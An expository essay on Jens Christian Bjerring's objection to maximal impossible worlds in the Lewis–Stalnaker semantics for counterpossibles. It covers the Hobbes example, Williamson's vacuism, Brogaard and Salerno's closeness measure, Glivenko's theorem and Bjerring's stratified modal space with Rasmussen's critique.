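# Bjerring's objection to impossible-worlds semantics for counterpossibles

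## What is a counterpossible, and why use impossible worlds to evaluate it?

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A had been true, C would have been true", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. The stock example concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, that is, to construct with ruler and compass a square equal in area to a given circle. The construction is mathematically impossible. Still, compare these two sentences:

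- If Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians of the day would have been surprised.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would have been thrilled.

The first sentence sounds true and the second false. Jens Christian Bjerring's 2014 paper *On Counterpossibles* starts from this pair. The best-known theory of counterfactuals makes both sentences true, and the most popular repair adds worlds where impossible things happen. Bjerring objects to the usual form of that repair.

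Philosophers and mathematicians often reason with such sentences. A logic teacher may say that if intuitionistic logic were correct, the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") would fail. If classical logic is necessarily correct, that sentence is a counterpossible. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, points to set theory, where people disagree about which axioms are true. On the common view that mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side holds a theory that could not have been true. Yet each side can work out what would follow if the other were right, and neither thinks that 1 would then equal 2.

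### The standard rule and the case for keeping it

The standard semantics for counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and ranks them by closeness, meaning similarity to the actual world in the respects that matter. In Lewis's version, if A is possible, the counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is true if some possible world with A and C true is closer than any possible world with A true and C false. The definition is comparative because there may be no closest world where A is true. For example, there is no closest world where someone drank more beer than they actually did, because for any extra amount, half of it would be a smaller departure from the facts.

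Now apply the semantics to the children. To make the sentence false there would have to be a possible world where Hobbes squares the circle and the children are not thrilled. But there is no possible world where Hobbes squares the circle, so there is no counterexample, and the sentence counts as true. The sentence about the mathematicians is true for the same reason, and so is its opposite, that they would have yawned. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, compares the claim that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants, which is true if the office has no zebras. (Strictly, the comparative clause alone would make counterpossibles false, since no possible world has A and C true either. Lewis adds a separate clause that makes a counterfactual true when its antecedent holds in no possible world.)

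Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true simply because their antecedents are impossible. Nonvacuists deny this. Timothy Williamson defends vacuism in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. One of his arguments needs only the premise that if A could not be true without C, then C would be true if A were. An impossible A cannot be true at all, so it cannot be true without C, whatever C is. The premise then implies that every counterpossible is true.

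Williamson also appeals to proof by contradiction. Suppose p were the largest prime, and let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. No prime up to p divides p! + 1, so p! + 1 would be prime. But it is larger than p, so it would also be composite. A mathematician explaining why there is no largest prime can naturally assert both conditionals and conclude that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite. All three conditionals are counterpossibles, and the third has an absurd consequent. Nonvacuists want to be able to call conditionals like the third false, so, Williamson argues, they put good mathematical explanations at risk.

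Williamson also explains why the sentence about the thrilled children sounds false even if it is true. He thinks people rely on a fallible heuristic. Once they accept "if A, C", they reject "if A, not C", and vice versa. This works whenever A is possible. In the Hobbes case, people imagine some geometry in a private room, conclude that the children would not have cared, and reject the opposite conditional without considering whether the geometry was possible. Williamson finds the same habit in judgments about "every". "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs" sounds false, but it is true in modern logic if Oxford has no dolphins.

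Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, answer each argument. They think nonvacuists should reject premises like the one about A and C, because such principles make any contradiction counterfactually imply any other. They answer the argument about primes by appealing to context. Whether Julius Caesar would have used catapults or the atom bomb if he had commanded in Korea depends on what the speakers hold fixed. During a proof, people hold ordinary arithmetic fixed, so the conditionals about p! + 1 are true. When people discuss what the physical world would be like if there were a largest prime, they cannot hold all of arithmetic fixed. Williamson anticipated this reply and objects that context may change how worlds are ranked without changing which worlds are in the ranking. The Caesar case does not settle that, because both of its answers concern possible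 worlds.

Berto and colleagues' reply to the heuristic is more damaging, although one of its two pairs of conditionals works less well than the other. The first pair is "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining." Both seem true, but someone following the heuristic would reject one. The second pair is "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday." Both seem false, and the heuristic can't explain this, because it applies only once someone has accepted one of the pair, and nobody has accepted either. Williamson can accommodate the rain pair, since he uses conditionals of the same form to show that the heuristic is fallible, and he thinks reflection can override it. (Kocurek notes that this makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample.)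 The Tuesday pair needs some other explanation. So does the fact, which Kocurek also raises, that many philosophers still judge some counterpossibles false when they know that the antecedent is impossible.

Bjerring assumes nonvacuism without arguing for it, and grants that others may dispute it. He asks whether the semantics that most nonvacuists use can yield the verdicts they want.

### Adding impossible worlds

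The extended Lewis–Stalnaker semantics applies the same rule to impossible worlds as well as possible ones. A counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent C is true if some world, possible or impossible, where A and C are true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. In some worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, the children are thrilled, and in others they stay sick and indifferent. A world where they stay indifferent departs less from the actual seventeenth century, because nothing about a geometrical construction in Europe would have reached or helped them. No world where they are thrilled is closer than every world where they are indifferent, so the sentence is false, as it should be.

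Most philosophers take worlds, possible and impossible, to be representations. Bjerring treats them as sets of sentences, and a sentence is true in a world if it belongs to the set. A set can contain "there is a round square" without itself being round, square or paradoxical. Nolan observes that anyone who builds possible worlds out of sentences has probably already accepted the sets that would serve as impossible worlds. Lewis instead thought of possible worlds as concrete universes, as real as this one, and on that view an impossible world would be a place where contradictions are literally true.

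A maximal world contains, for every sentence, that sentence or its negation. A partial world contains neither for some sentences. On this construction, possible worlds are the maximal sets that are also consistent, and each contains everything that follows from its members by classical logic. Impossible worlds cannot in general contain all their classical consequences, because a contradiction classically entails every sentence (logicians call this explosion), so an inconsistent set that did would contain every sentence.

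Bjerring takes from Francesco Berto a distinction between two conceptions of impossible worlds. "American" worlds are classically inconsistent sets of sentences. They may be maximal or partial, and they need not obey any particular logic. An "Australian" world is closed under some non-classical logic, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its members by that logic. A world closed under intuitionistic logic, for instance, can lack an instance of "A or not A" but must contain every intuitionistic consequence of its members. Bjerring's target is the American conception with all worlds maximal, which he regards as standard. His own proposal, which he calls a stratified modal space, develops the Australian conception.

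### Nolan's worlds

On Nolan's account, for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. This is because we can ask what would be the case if any given logical principle failed, even one that most non-classical logics keep, such as the step from "A and B" to "A". Suppose every world, including the impossible ones, obeyed some weakened logic L. Then no world would represent L as failing, and the absurd conditional "if L were not correct, exactly the theorems of L would be valid" could not be false. The same problem arises for any choice of L. Nolan concludes that logic itself can stay classical and that we should use the conditional to reason about impossibilities.

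Nolan also allows partial worlds. Suppose that only two things were the case: that there is a red rose, and that there is a red apple. Nolan says it would not then be the case that some flower has the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third thing. The nearest world for this antecedent contains only those two propositions and leaves all others undecided.

Nolan says less about closeness. The world where every proposition is true is very far away, while a world just like this one except that Hobbes secretly succeeds is much nearer. Nolan also proposes a "Strangeness of Impossibility Condition", on which any possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. Berto and colleagues show that this condition would preserve the ordinary logic of counterfactuals whenever the antecedent is possible. But Nolan offers it only as a conjecture about how people judge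 similarity, and doubts that they always follow it. Suppose intuitionistic logic led to breakthroughs across mathematics and technology that nobody could have reached otherwise. Someone might reasonably say that it would then turn out to be correct, yet those breakthroughs are possible, and in every possible world where they happen classical logic is still (by assumption) the right one.

### Brogaard and Salerno's measure of closeness

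Brogaard and Salerno (2012), in *Remarks on counterpossibles*, try to define closeness more exactly. For simplicity, they make all worlds maximal, so that there are only two truth values. They first reject an obvious measure, on which a world is closer the more actual truths it contains. Their counterexample uses paraconsistent logic, which rejects explosion. Take two worlds that both contain "paraconsistent logic is correct". One also contains "explosion is valid", and the other contains its negation. Since explosion is in fact valid, the first world contains one more actual truth and so counts as closer. The measure therefore gives the absurd result that if paraconsistent logic were correct, explosion would still be valid.

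Their own definition has two steps. First, the closer of two impossible worlds is the one with fewer sentences that formally contradict the relevant background facts, which are determined by the conversational context. Second, if the worlds tie, the closer one is the one that preserves more a priori implications between sentences. For example, a speaker who understands the words knows without investigation that if paraconsistent logic is correct, then explosion is not valid. The world that preserves this implication is therefore closer, and the absurd conditional is false. Logical truths do not count as a priori by default for this purpose, because the implication would otherwise be lost.

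Baras, in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, proves that the definition still gives the wrong result. Suppose we add the sentence "water is H2O" to one of the closest worlds where water is not H2O. The sentence is actually true, so it contradicts no background fact, and the world remains at least as close by the first step. Adding a sentence also destroys no existing implications, so the same holds for the second step. The enlarged world is therefore also among the closest worlds where water is not H2O, even though water is H2O there too. The account thus implies that if water had not been H2O, it might have been H2O.

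However, the second step counts implications in a world's favour but never counts clashes against it. Baras considers a revision that counts clashes instead. If two worlds tie on background facts, the closer is the one with fewer sentences that contradict an a priori implication of another sentence in the same world. This can rule out the water case, but the number of clashes in a world is always either zero or infinite. Suppose a world contains a sentence q and also something that implies not-q. Every sentence implies itself, so the world has implications on both sides. Because the world is maximal, it also contains either "not not q" or its negation, either "not not not q" or its negation, and so on forever, and whichever it contains contradicts one side or the other. A priori connections can therefore affect the ranking only if some world contains the antecedent and all the background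 facts without any clash.

Baras also objects that the theory doesn't specify which facts are background facts, which seems the more serious problem for anyone hoping to use it. The theory gives the right answer about Hobbes because we have chosen to count the children's indifference as a background fact. The revised account is very hard to refute, but it also makes no substantial predictions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009, revised April 2023) describes the structure, closeness and ordering of impossible worlds as "quite open". It finds no general principle with enough intuitive support to settle how badly behaved these worlds may be, and reports several proposed counterexamples to the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. Kocurek describes a view between vacuism and nonvacuism, on which a counterpossible can be false when it concerns what follows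 from someone's evidence, but is trivially true when it concerns how the world itself would have gone.

Bjerring's argument does not depend on an agreed measure of closeness, because he holds that the details largely don't affect its central steps. He traces the problem to maximality, which Brogaard and Salerno require of every world but Nolan does not.

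## How does Bjerring show that maximal impossible worlds give wrong verdicts?

Bjerring first proves that every maximal, classically inconsistent world contains at least one of a few very simple combinations of sentences that classical logic forbids. He then asks what would have been true if intuitionistic logic had been correct. Intuitionistic logic also forbids all of these combinations, so every such world violates it.

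### The lemma

The proof uses classical propositional logic, in a language with ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"). A set of sentences is consistent if some assignment of truth and falsity to its simplest sentences, the atoms, makes every member true. The usual rules apply: ¬A is true exactly when A is false, and A∧B is true exactly when A and B are both true. According to the lemma, every maximal, inconsistent set contains at least one of the following violations:

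- a contradiction, A together with ¬A;
- a conjunction with a denied conjunct, A∧B together with ¬A or ¬B (or both);
- a denied conjunction of accepted sentences, ¬(A∧B) together with A and B.

The contrapositive is easiest to prove. Suppose a maximal set contains no violations. For any sentence A, it contains A or ¬A because it is maximal, but not both because that would be a contradiction. It also contains A∧B exactly when it contains both A and B. If it contained A∧B but lacked A, it would have to contain ¬A, and containing a conjunction along with the negation of one of its conjuncts is a violation. If it contained A and B but lacked A∧B, it would have to contain ¬(A∧B), which is also a violation.

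Now call an atom true if it is in the set and false if it isn't. Membership in the set follows the same rules for "not" and "and" as truth does. Working up from the atoms to longer sentences, we find that a sentence is true exactly when it is in the set. This assignment makes every member true, so the set is consistent. An inconsistent maximal set must therefore contain a violation. (In his own version of this step, Bjerring assumes only that shorter sentences in the set are true. The case of negation also requires that shorter sentences outside the set are false, but this is easy to add.)

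The proof needs maximality to get from the absence of a sentence to the presence of its negation. A set with just two members, "it is cold and wet" and "it is not the case that it is wet and cold", is inconsistent but contains none of the three violations. To make it maximal, we have to add "it is cold" or its negation, and "it is wet" or its negation. If we deny either, the first sentence has a denied conjunct. If we accept both, the second sentence denies a conjunction of accepted sentences.

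In *Counterpossibles and the nature of impossible worlds*, Rasmussen (2016) notes that nothing important depends on using "not" and "and". Another adequate set of connectives would give a different list of violations.

### Which worlds matter

The argument also needs a premise about which worlds are relevant. Propositional logic treats "intuitionistic logic is correct" as an atom, so a consistent set can contain it. Bjerring grants this but thinks such sets aren't the relevant worlds. If someone asks what would have happened had a law of nature been false, we consider a world where things behave differently, not one that matches ours except for containing the sentence "the law is false". He therefore assumes that the closest worlds for a counterlogical (a counterpossible that supposes classical logic false or another logic correct) are always classically inconsistent.

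Brogaard and Salerno would find this hard to reject, because they define impossible worlds as maximal sets that lack some consequence of their members (plus the world that contains every sentence). A maximal set that lacks a consequence of its members contains the negation of that consequence, so it is inconsistent. This includes the two worlds in their example about paraconsistent logic, which they call formally consistent because neither contains a sentence and its negation. Those worlds match the actual one except for a few listed sentences, so they contain actual truths such as "paraconsistent logic is not correct, and snow is white" along with the denial of the first conjunct.

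### One closest world, or several that tie

Let S be the supposition that intuitionistic logic is correct and A∧B is true. Bjerring begins with the conditional that if S were true, A and B would both be true. This conditional ought to be true because intuitionistic logic, like classical logic, lets us infer each conjunct from a conjunction.

Suppose first that a single world where S holds is closer than all the others. By the premise about relevant worlds, it is inconsistent, so it contains a violation. Suppose it contains both C and ¬C, where C is, for example, "it is snowing in Oslo". The semantics then implies that if S, it would be snowing in Oslo and also not snowing in Oslo. That is false, because intuitionistic logic allows no contradictions. The semantics also gives a false verdict if the world instead contains one of the violations involving a conjunction, since intuitionistic logic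 rules those out too. The conditional about A and B isn't strictly necessary here, because the closest world contains some violation whether or not it contains A and B.

However, Lewis allowed worlds to tie for closeness. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither outcome is closer to the facts. So it is not true that they would both have been French, nor that they would both have been Italian. A defender of maximal worlds can try to remove the unwanted contradictions by appealing to such ties.

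To see how, take a maximal, consistent set that contains "intuitionistic logic is correct", A∧B, A, B and two other atoms, A1 and B1. Adding ¬A1 to this set makes one world, and adding ¬B1 instead makes another. (Baras uses worlds of this kind, with one sentence added, for a different purpose.) Every violation in the first world involves ¬A1, because the rest of that world is consistent. The second world doesn't contain ¬A1, so the two worlds have no violation in common. If they tie as the closest worlds where S holds, no particular violation comes out as something that would have been true. The conditional about A and B is still true, because both worlds contain A and B.

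But the tie also makes some true conditionals false. If intuitionistic logic were correct, A1 and ¬A1 would never both be true. The semantics gives this result only if some world without that contradiction is closer than every world with it, and one of the tied worlds has it. The same goes for B1. Because of the tie, the semantics implies only that each contradiction might be true, not that it would be, but intuitionistic logic rules out even that. Adding more tied worlds doesn't help, because each violates intuitionistic logic in its own way.

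Bjerring describes his tied worlds a little differently, as containing contradictions but no violations that involve conjunctions. Strictly speaking, there are no such worlds, because any maximal world with A1 and ¬A1 contains either A1∧A1, which then has a denied conjunct, or ¬(A1∧A1), which denies a conjunction of accepted sentences. He acknowledges that he is simplifying somewhat, and the construction above shows that this does no harm.

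### Other logics, and the limit on scope

Bjerring's reasoning also yields counterexamples from other suppositions about logic, provided that all three kinds of violation should still be ruled out under them. He gives two further examples, three-valued logic and supervaluationism. In the three-valued logics of Kleene and Łukasiewicz, a sentence can be true, false or something in between. In supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise, so "he is bald" may be neither true nor false of a man with thinning hair. Bivalence, the principle that every sentence is true or false, fails on both approaches. But as in classical logic, if A∧B is true, so are A and B, and A and ¬A are never both true. If either approach were correct, there would still be no violations, but a maximal impossible world has to contain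 one.

These examples also raise a more direct problem for maximal worlds. If three-valued logic were correct, some sentences would be neither true nor false. The natural way to represent such a sentence is with a world that contains neither it nor its negation, but every maximal world contains at least one of them.

Paraconsistent logic, which Brogaard and Salerno use for their main example, is easier for them to handle. Some paraconsistent logics allow a sentence to be both true and false, and a maximal world can contain C and ¬C while obeying such a logic. If several such worlds tie for closest, the semantics doesn't imply that any particular contradiction would have been true. The claim that C and ¬C would never both be true does come out false, but that seems acceptable, since the logic allows both to be true.

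Bjerring limits his conclusion to counterlogicals. Many people think it is metaphysically impossible for water not to be H2O, but a set of sentences can contain "water is not H2O" without breaking any law of propositional logic, so the lemma doesn't apply. He says the same of mathematical impossibilities, insofar as we can represent them without logically impossible worlds. The argument therefore shows that maximal worlds can't provide a general semantics for counterpossibles, but not that they give the wrong answer about Hobbes and the sick children. Rasmussen adds that a defender can't avoid the problem by counting metaphysical impossibility as a kind of inconsistency, because worlds where intuitionistic logic is true would still contain the violations.

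### Why no maximal world does better

The intuitionistic example works because a sentence is provable in classical propositional logic exactly when its double negation is provable in intuitionistic propositional logic. This is a theorem of the logician Valery Glivenko, which De Jongh (2012) states and proves in *Glivenko and the negative translation for IPC*.

Suppose a finite collection of sentences is classically inconsistent, and let K be their conjunction. Classical logic then proves ¬K, so by the theorem intuitionistic logic proves ¬¬¬K. Intuitionistic logic lets us reduce three negations to one, although it does not generally let us cancel two. It therefore proves ¬K, so the collection is intuitionistically inconsistent too. The converse holds because classical logic proves everything that intuitionistic logic does. The result extends to infinite collections because any derivation of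 a contradiction uses only finitely many premises.

So the two propositional logics agree about which sets are consistent but disagree about what follows from a consistent set. A set that obeys intuitionistic logic can differ from a classical world by leaving sentences out, for instance by containing neither A nor ¬A, but a maximal set must contain one of the two.

Rasmussen distinguishes two things we might mean by saying that intuitionistic logic is true at a world. We might mean that the world contains the sentence "intuitionistic logic is true", or that the world is closed under intuitionistic logic and consistent by its standards. Given Glivenko's theorem, neither reading helps the defender of maximal worlds. Plenty of maximal, classically inconsistent worlds contain the sentence, but no such world obeys intuitionistic logic.

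This explanation holds only for propositional logic, which leaves a gap in the objection. Espíndola (2013), in *A short proof of Glivenko theorems for intermediate predicate logics*, shows that in logic with "every" and "some", adding excluded middle for all sentences to intuitionistic logic doesn't yield classical logic. So a maximal set could obey intuitionistic logic and be classically inconsistent.

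One example comes from an imagined investigation with endless stages. At each stage, infinitely many objects have turned out to be red and infinitely many are unsettled. At the next stage, all the unsettled objects turn out to be red, and infinitely many new unsettled ones appear. In the standard models of intuitionistic logic, the negation of a sentence holds at a stage if the sentence doesn't hold then or at any later stage. So "nothing is not red" holds, because every object eventually turns out to be red. "Not everything is red" also holds, because there are always unsettled objects. These two sentences contradict each other in classical logic. Every stage has the same structure, so (if the language has no names for unsettled objects) each sentence holds either at all stages or at none. If it holds at none, its negation holds at all of them. The sentences that hold therefore form a maximal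 set.

Bjerring defines logical impossibility in terms of propositional logic, so he would have to classify this world as possible. Yet it is impossible by the standards of full classical logic, and it is the kind of world he wanted impossible worlds for, one where intuitionistic logic governs the truths. If the closest world where S holds is like this, it contains A and B and none of the three violations. A defender of maximal worlds could use such a world to answer the intuitionistic example as stated. The same answer doesn't work for three-valued logic, where the world must lack both some sentence and its negation.

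### Worlds that get closer without end

Lewis's semantics also allows for cases where no world is closest, as in the example of ever smaller amounts of extra beer. Berto and colleagues point out that the dispute over vacuism doesn't depend on whether there is always a closest world, and Bjerring thinks his objection doesn't either. He argues that the reasoning about a single closest world still applies as long as some world with A and B is closer than any world with A∧B but not both conjuncts.

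That doesn't follow. Let M be a maximal, consistent set that contains "intuitionistic logic is correct", A∧B, A, B and infinitely many atoms A1, A2, A3, .... Let w1 be M with ¬A1 added, w2 be M with ¬A2 added, and so on. Suppose that each of these worlds is closer than the one before, and that all other worlds where S holds are further away.

Only w5 contains the contradiction between A5 and ¬A5, and w6 is closer, so it is false that if S, A5 and ¬A5 would both be true. From w6 onwards no world contains this contradiction, so it is true that if S, they would not both be true. The same goes for every other violation, since each involves an added sentence that appears in only one world. The mistake is to assume that if a world containing a contradiction is closer than every world that lacks A or B, it must also be closer than every world that lacks that contradiction.

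Still, each world in the sequence contains some contradiction. The table compares the verdicts, assuming the single closest world contains A1 and ¬A1. In the last row, a contradiction counts as true in a world if the world contains both halves.

| If S, then... | Correct verdict | One closest world | Two tied worlds | Endless sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B would both be true | true | true | true | true |
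| A1 and ¬A1 would both be true | false | true | false | false |
| A1 and ¬A1 would never both be true | true | false | false | true |
| some contradiction or other would be true | false | true | true | true |

How much of the objection survives depends on whether "some" belongs outside or inside the conditional. Bjerring writes his problem conditionals with "for some C" in brackets at the end, which allows either reading. If "some" is outside, the claim is that there is a particular sentence C such that, if S, C and ¬C would both be true. If it is inside, the claim is that if S, some contradiction or other would be true. Similarly, if a lottery had been held, someone would have won it, but there may be no particular person who would have won. Bjerring seems to intend the outside reading, because he treats these conditionals as instances of a schema about particular violations and accepts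 that ties make them false. On that reading, the endless sequence is a counterexample to his claim.

The inside reading gives a shorter and stronger argument. Every relevant world contains a violation, so the semantics implies that if S, there would be some violation or other. This holds however we rank the worlds, so we don't need to treat ties and endless sequences separately.

A defender could reply that, in this semantics, what is true at a world depends only on which sentences it contains. Each world in the sequence could contain the sentence "no contradiction is true", and the semantics would then correctly imply that if S, no contradiction would be true. But that sentence would be a label that doesn't match the rest of the world's contents, and the analogy with laws of nature was supposed to rule out such labels. If labels were enough, the defender could have used a consistent world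 labelled "intuitionistic logic is correct" from the start, without the sequence.

The ordering is also very artificial. Unlike in the beer case, there is no reason why each world should be a smaller departure from the facts than the one before, since a contradiction about A2 is no smaller than one about A1. Bacon's *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* discusses a more principled case, in which one world is at least as close as another if the days on which it breaks certain rules are a subset of the days on which the other does. If we rank w1, w2 and the rest by their violations, none is closer than any other, because no world's violations are a subset of another's. We could instead start with a world that has contradictions about all the atoms and remove them one at a time, so that each world has strictly fewer violations than the last. But a world with just one of those contradictions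 would have fewer still, so by the same principle the closest worlds would again be w1, w2 and the rest, with no ranking among them.

Another option is to rank worlds by how many steps of inference it takes to reach an obvious impossibility. Schoonen (2016), in *Thinking the Impossible*, considers an ordering of this kind, taken from the philosopher Mark Jago, in which a world is further away if it takes fewer steps. Among partial worlds, there is no limit to how many steps it can take. The lemma sets a limit for maximal worlds, because every violation on its list is at most two simple steps from a sentence of the form A∧¬A.

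Brogaard and Salerno couldn't use the endless sequence anyway, because they interpret "closest" as "most relevantly similar". In the beer case, they count worlds with an extra pint, half pint or quarter pint as equally relevant. If they treat the endless sequence the same way, all of its worlds tie, and the conditional "if S were true, A1 and ¬A1 would never both be true" is once again false.

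## Do partial worlds, or worlds governed by other logics, solve the problem?

Bjerring sees two ways to keep the extended Lewis–Stalnaker semantics without requiring impossible worlds to be maximal. One is to admit partial worlds, as Nolan does. The other is to require every world to obey some logic, but let different worlds obey different logics. He finds the second more promising but doesn't commit to either.

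### Partial worlds

A partial world can lack a sentence without containing its negation, so the proof of the lemma fails. Suppose once more that intuitionistic logic is correct and A∧B is true. A partial world can contain only this supposition and what follows from it by intuitionistic logic, including A and B. Such a world contains none of the three violations. If it is the closest world, all the conditionals that caused trouble for maximal worlds get the correct verdict.

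The rule for counterfactuals needs a small change, from "C is false" to "C is not true", because a sentence is now false in a world only if the world contains its negation. For example, let D be an unproved mathematical conjecture, and consider "if intuitionistic logic were correct, D or ¬D would be true". An intuitionist would not grant this without a proof or a refutation of D. But the negation of "D or ¬D" implies both ¬D and ¬¬D, which is a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic. So "D or ¬D" is not false in any consistent world that obeys the logic, and the conditional would be true under the old rule. Under the new rule, a world that merely lacks "D or ¬D" can be a counterexample.

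Bjerring assumes that every set of sentences counts as a world, since he knows of no precise way to separate those that count from those that don't. But then whether a counterpossible is true depends almost entirely on which worlds are closest. For any two sentences A and C, some worlds contain both and others contain A without C, so we can make any counterpossible true or false by ranking the worlds suitably, except perhaps "if A were true, A would be true".

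He objects that worlds like these explain very little. If intuitionistic logic were correct and A∧B true, A would be true, but the way the worlds are built doesn't guarantee this. Many partial worlds contain the supposition but lack A. We can say that these worlds are further away, but presumably we say so because we already know that A follows from A∧B in intuitionistic logic. He concludes that we might as well do without the worlds.

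In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring faces a similar choice about knowledge, where someone knows a sentence if it is true in every world that their knowledge leaves open. If all worlds are possible, everyone knows every logical truth, but if every set of sentences is a world, someone can know A∧B without knowing A. Bjerring wants to describe people between these extremes, who may miss a long proof but never an obvious step. So he wants a collection of worlds that includes impossible ones but no blatantly impossible ones. A world is blatantly impossible if a contradiction follows from its sentences in at most one step of inference.

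He proves that no such collection exists if all worlds are maximal. The proof is essentially that of the lemma, with "if... then" in place of "and". Every maximal, inconsistent set contains either a contradiction, or A and "if A then B" together with ¬B, or the denial of "if A then B" together with ¬A or B. Each of these is at most one step from a contradiction, given a rule that lets people infer both A and ¬B from the denied conditional. (Without that rule it might take two or three steps, which would hardly help.)

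Partial worlds avoid this result too, but Bjerring doubts that all of them are suitable. A world where A∧B is true and everything else is undecided seems useless for describing even a minimally rational person, who would see at once that A is true. He leaves the question of how partial a world may be for later work.

Bjerring also considers the suggestion that the well-behaved worlds are already among all the sets, so we can attend only to those. He agrees, but asks for a method of picking them out. His complaint about counterfactuals is also put more fairly as a request for such a method. A world with A∧B but not A does no harm if it is far away, and this semantics relies on closeness to keep it there, but we lack an independent account of why it is far away.

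### Stratified modal space

Bjerring's own proposal begins with a list of logics. For each logic, the sets of sentences closed under it form that logic's space. In the classical case, we keep only the maximal sets and discard the set of all sentences, which leaves exactly the possible worlds. The whole collection of spaces is stratified modal space. To handle logics with more than two truth values, he lets sentences belong to a world to a degree between 0 and 1, so the middle value of a three-valued logic can be 0.5.

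He places two conditions on closeness. The first is a version of Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which puts every possible world closer than any impossible one. The second is new, the Relative Closeness Condition. It applies when the antecedent of a counterfactual presupposes that a certain logic is correct, and it puts the worlds in that logic's space closer than those in any other non-classical space. The idea is that if the logic had been correct, its laws would have held whatever else was different.

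From this he derives the Entailment Principle: if A presupposes that logic L is correct, and C follows from A in L, then "if A were true, C would be true" is true. The worlds in L's space are the closest, and they are all closed under L, so any of them that contains A also contains C. A world with A but not C must therefore lie in another space, further away.

If intuitionistic logic were correct and A∧B were true, A and B would both be true, since both follow from A∧B intuitionistically. But it should be false that, under the same supposition, some C and ¬C would both be true. Explosion holds in intuitionistic logic, so the only world in the space of intuitionistic worlds with both C and ¬C is the one that contains every sentence. Bjerring takes that world to be extremely remote. Worlds with at most one of the two sentences are closer, so the conditional is false. The same reasoning applies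 to the violations that involve conjunctions.

He also allows the intuitionistic space to exclude the world that contains every sentence. He doesn't mention that this creates an exception to the Entailment Principle. Suppose that intuitionistic logic is correct and that it is both snowing and not snowing. Every sentence follows from this intuitionistically, so by the Entailment Principle every sentence would be true. But without the world that contains every sentence, no world in the intuitionistic space contains the supposition. The closest worlds that do contain it obey other logics and lack many sentences, so the principle fails in this case, though nonvacuists might welcome that.

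### One logic is not enough

Brogaard and Salerno take up Nolan's objection that if every world obeyed the same weakened logic L, no world could represent L as failing. Bjerring replies that the objection works only against a theory with a single logic. In stratified modal space, we can evaluate a conditional that begins "if L were not correct" at worlds that obey some other logic. The Relative Closeness Condition doesn't prevent this, because the antecedent doesn't say which logic is correct.

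The objection extends to any list of logics. Rasmussen considers the conditional "if every inference valid in any of the listed logics were invalid, some inference valid in all of them would be valid". This is plainly false, but if each world obeys one of the listed logics, the antecedent is true at no world. Bjerring anticipates the problem and adds a logic, LX, with hardly any rules. Nearly every set of sentences is closed under LX, so its space contains worlds for nearly every impossibility.

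Rasmussen replies that stratified modal space now contains the same worlds as the partial one. The worlds Bjerring objected to, such as one where "intuitionistic logic is correct" and A∧B are true but A is not, are in the space of LX. Only the Relative Closeness Condition stops them from producing wrong verdicts, and a defender of partial worlds can also appeal to closeness.

Rasmussen's account needs two small corrections, neither of which affects his main point. He defines impossible worlds in the partial space as classically inconsistent sets. But by Glivenko's theorem, any set that is consistent in intuitionistic propositional logic is also classically consistent. His definition therefore excludes the worlds that rescue the intuitionistic example, and he should count every set of sentences as a world, as Bjerring does. The partial space would also need degrees of membership to match Bjerring's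 worlds for many-valued logics.

### What does it mean for a logic to be true at a world?

Rasmussen also argues that Bjerring's complaint about partial worlds confuses two readings of "intuitionistic logic is true at a world". It can mean that the world contains the sentence "intuitionistic logic is true", or that the world is closed under intuitionistic logic. If containing the sentence is enough, stratified modal space has unruly worlds too. If closure is required, there are no unruly worlds anywhere, since a world with A∧B but not A isn't closed under intuitionistic logic, so that logic isn't true there. Rasmussen leans towards the closure reading and thinks Bjerring is committed to it.

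But a serious problem with the closure reading is that it makes intuitionistic logic true at every possible world, including the actual one. A set closed under a strong logic is also closed under every weaker one, and possible worlds are closed under classical logic, which is stronger than intuitionistic logic. On this reading, supposing intuitionistic logic correct would not be contrary to fact, and "D or ¬D" would be true under that supposition for every D. The same goes for the three-valued logics of Kleene and Łukasiewicz, which are also weaker than classical logic. Closure concerns only which inferences a world respects, but an intuitionist also holds that excluded middle is not a law.

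The overlap between spaces also causes trouble for Bjerring. If LX has no rules that intuitionistic logic lacks, every intuitionistic world is closed under LX and so belongs to both spaces. If we suppose that intuitionistic logic is correct, the Relative Closeness Condition puts worlds in the intuitionistic space closer than any world in the space of LX, so a world in both would have to be closer than itself. Bjerring's wording, "a world... is closer", could mean only that some intuitionistic world is closer than every world of LX. But that world would also be a world of LX, so it would still have to be closer than itself.

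Rasmussen proposes a version of Bjerring's condition that doesn't mention spaces: if the antecedent presupposes that L is true, any world that obeys L is closer than any world that doesn't. He presents this as equivalent to Bjerring's condition and simpler, but it is also better, because no world both obeys L and fails to obey it. It also gives the Entailment Principle, with the same exceptions as before if we leave out the world that contains every sentence.

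However, Rasmussen's condition does not make classical worlds more distant when we suppose that a weaker logic is correct, since classical worlds obey that logic too. If we also accept the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, the closest worlds will be classical ones, perhaps with the sentence "intuitionistic logic is correct" added. The semantics then still implies that if intuitionistic logic were correct, D or ¬D would be true, even though intuitionistic logic leaves this open.

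### Two ways to separate the spaces

We could treat a world as a set of sentences paired with a logic. The same set could then form two different worlds, one intuitionistic and one governed by LX. Bjerring comes close to this when he speaks of worlds as "typed" by logics, but his official definition identifies a world with a set. If we add that "L is correct" is true only in worlds paired with L, then no classical world makes the intuitionistic supposition true, and no world has to be closer than itself.

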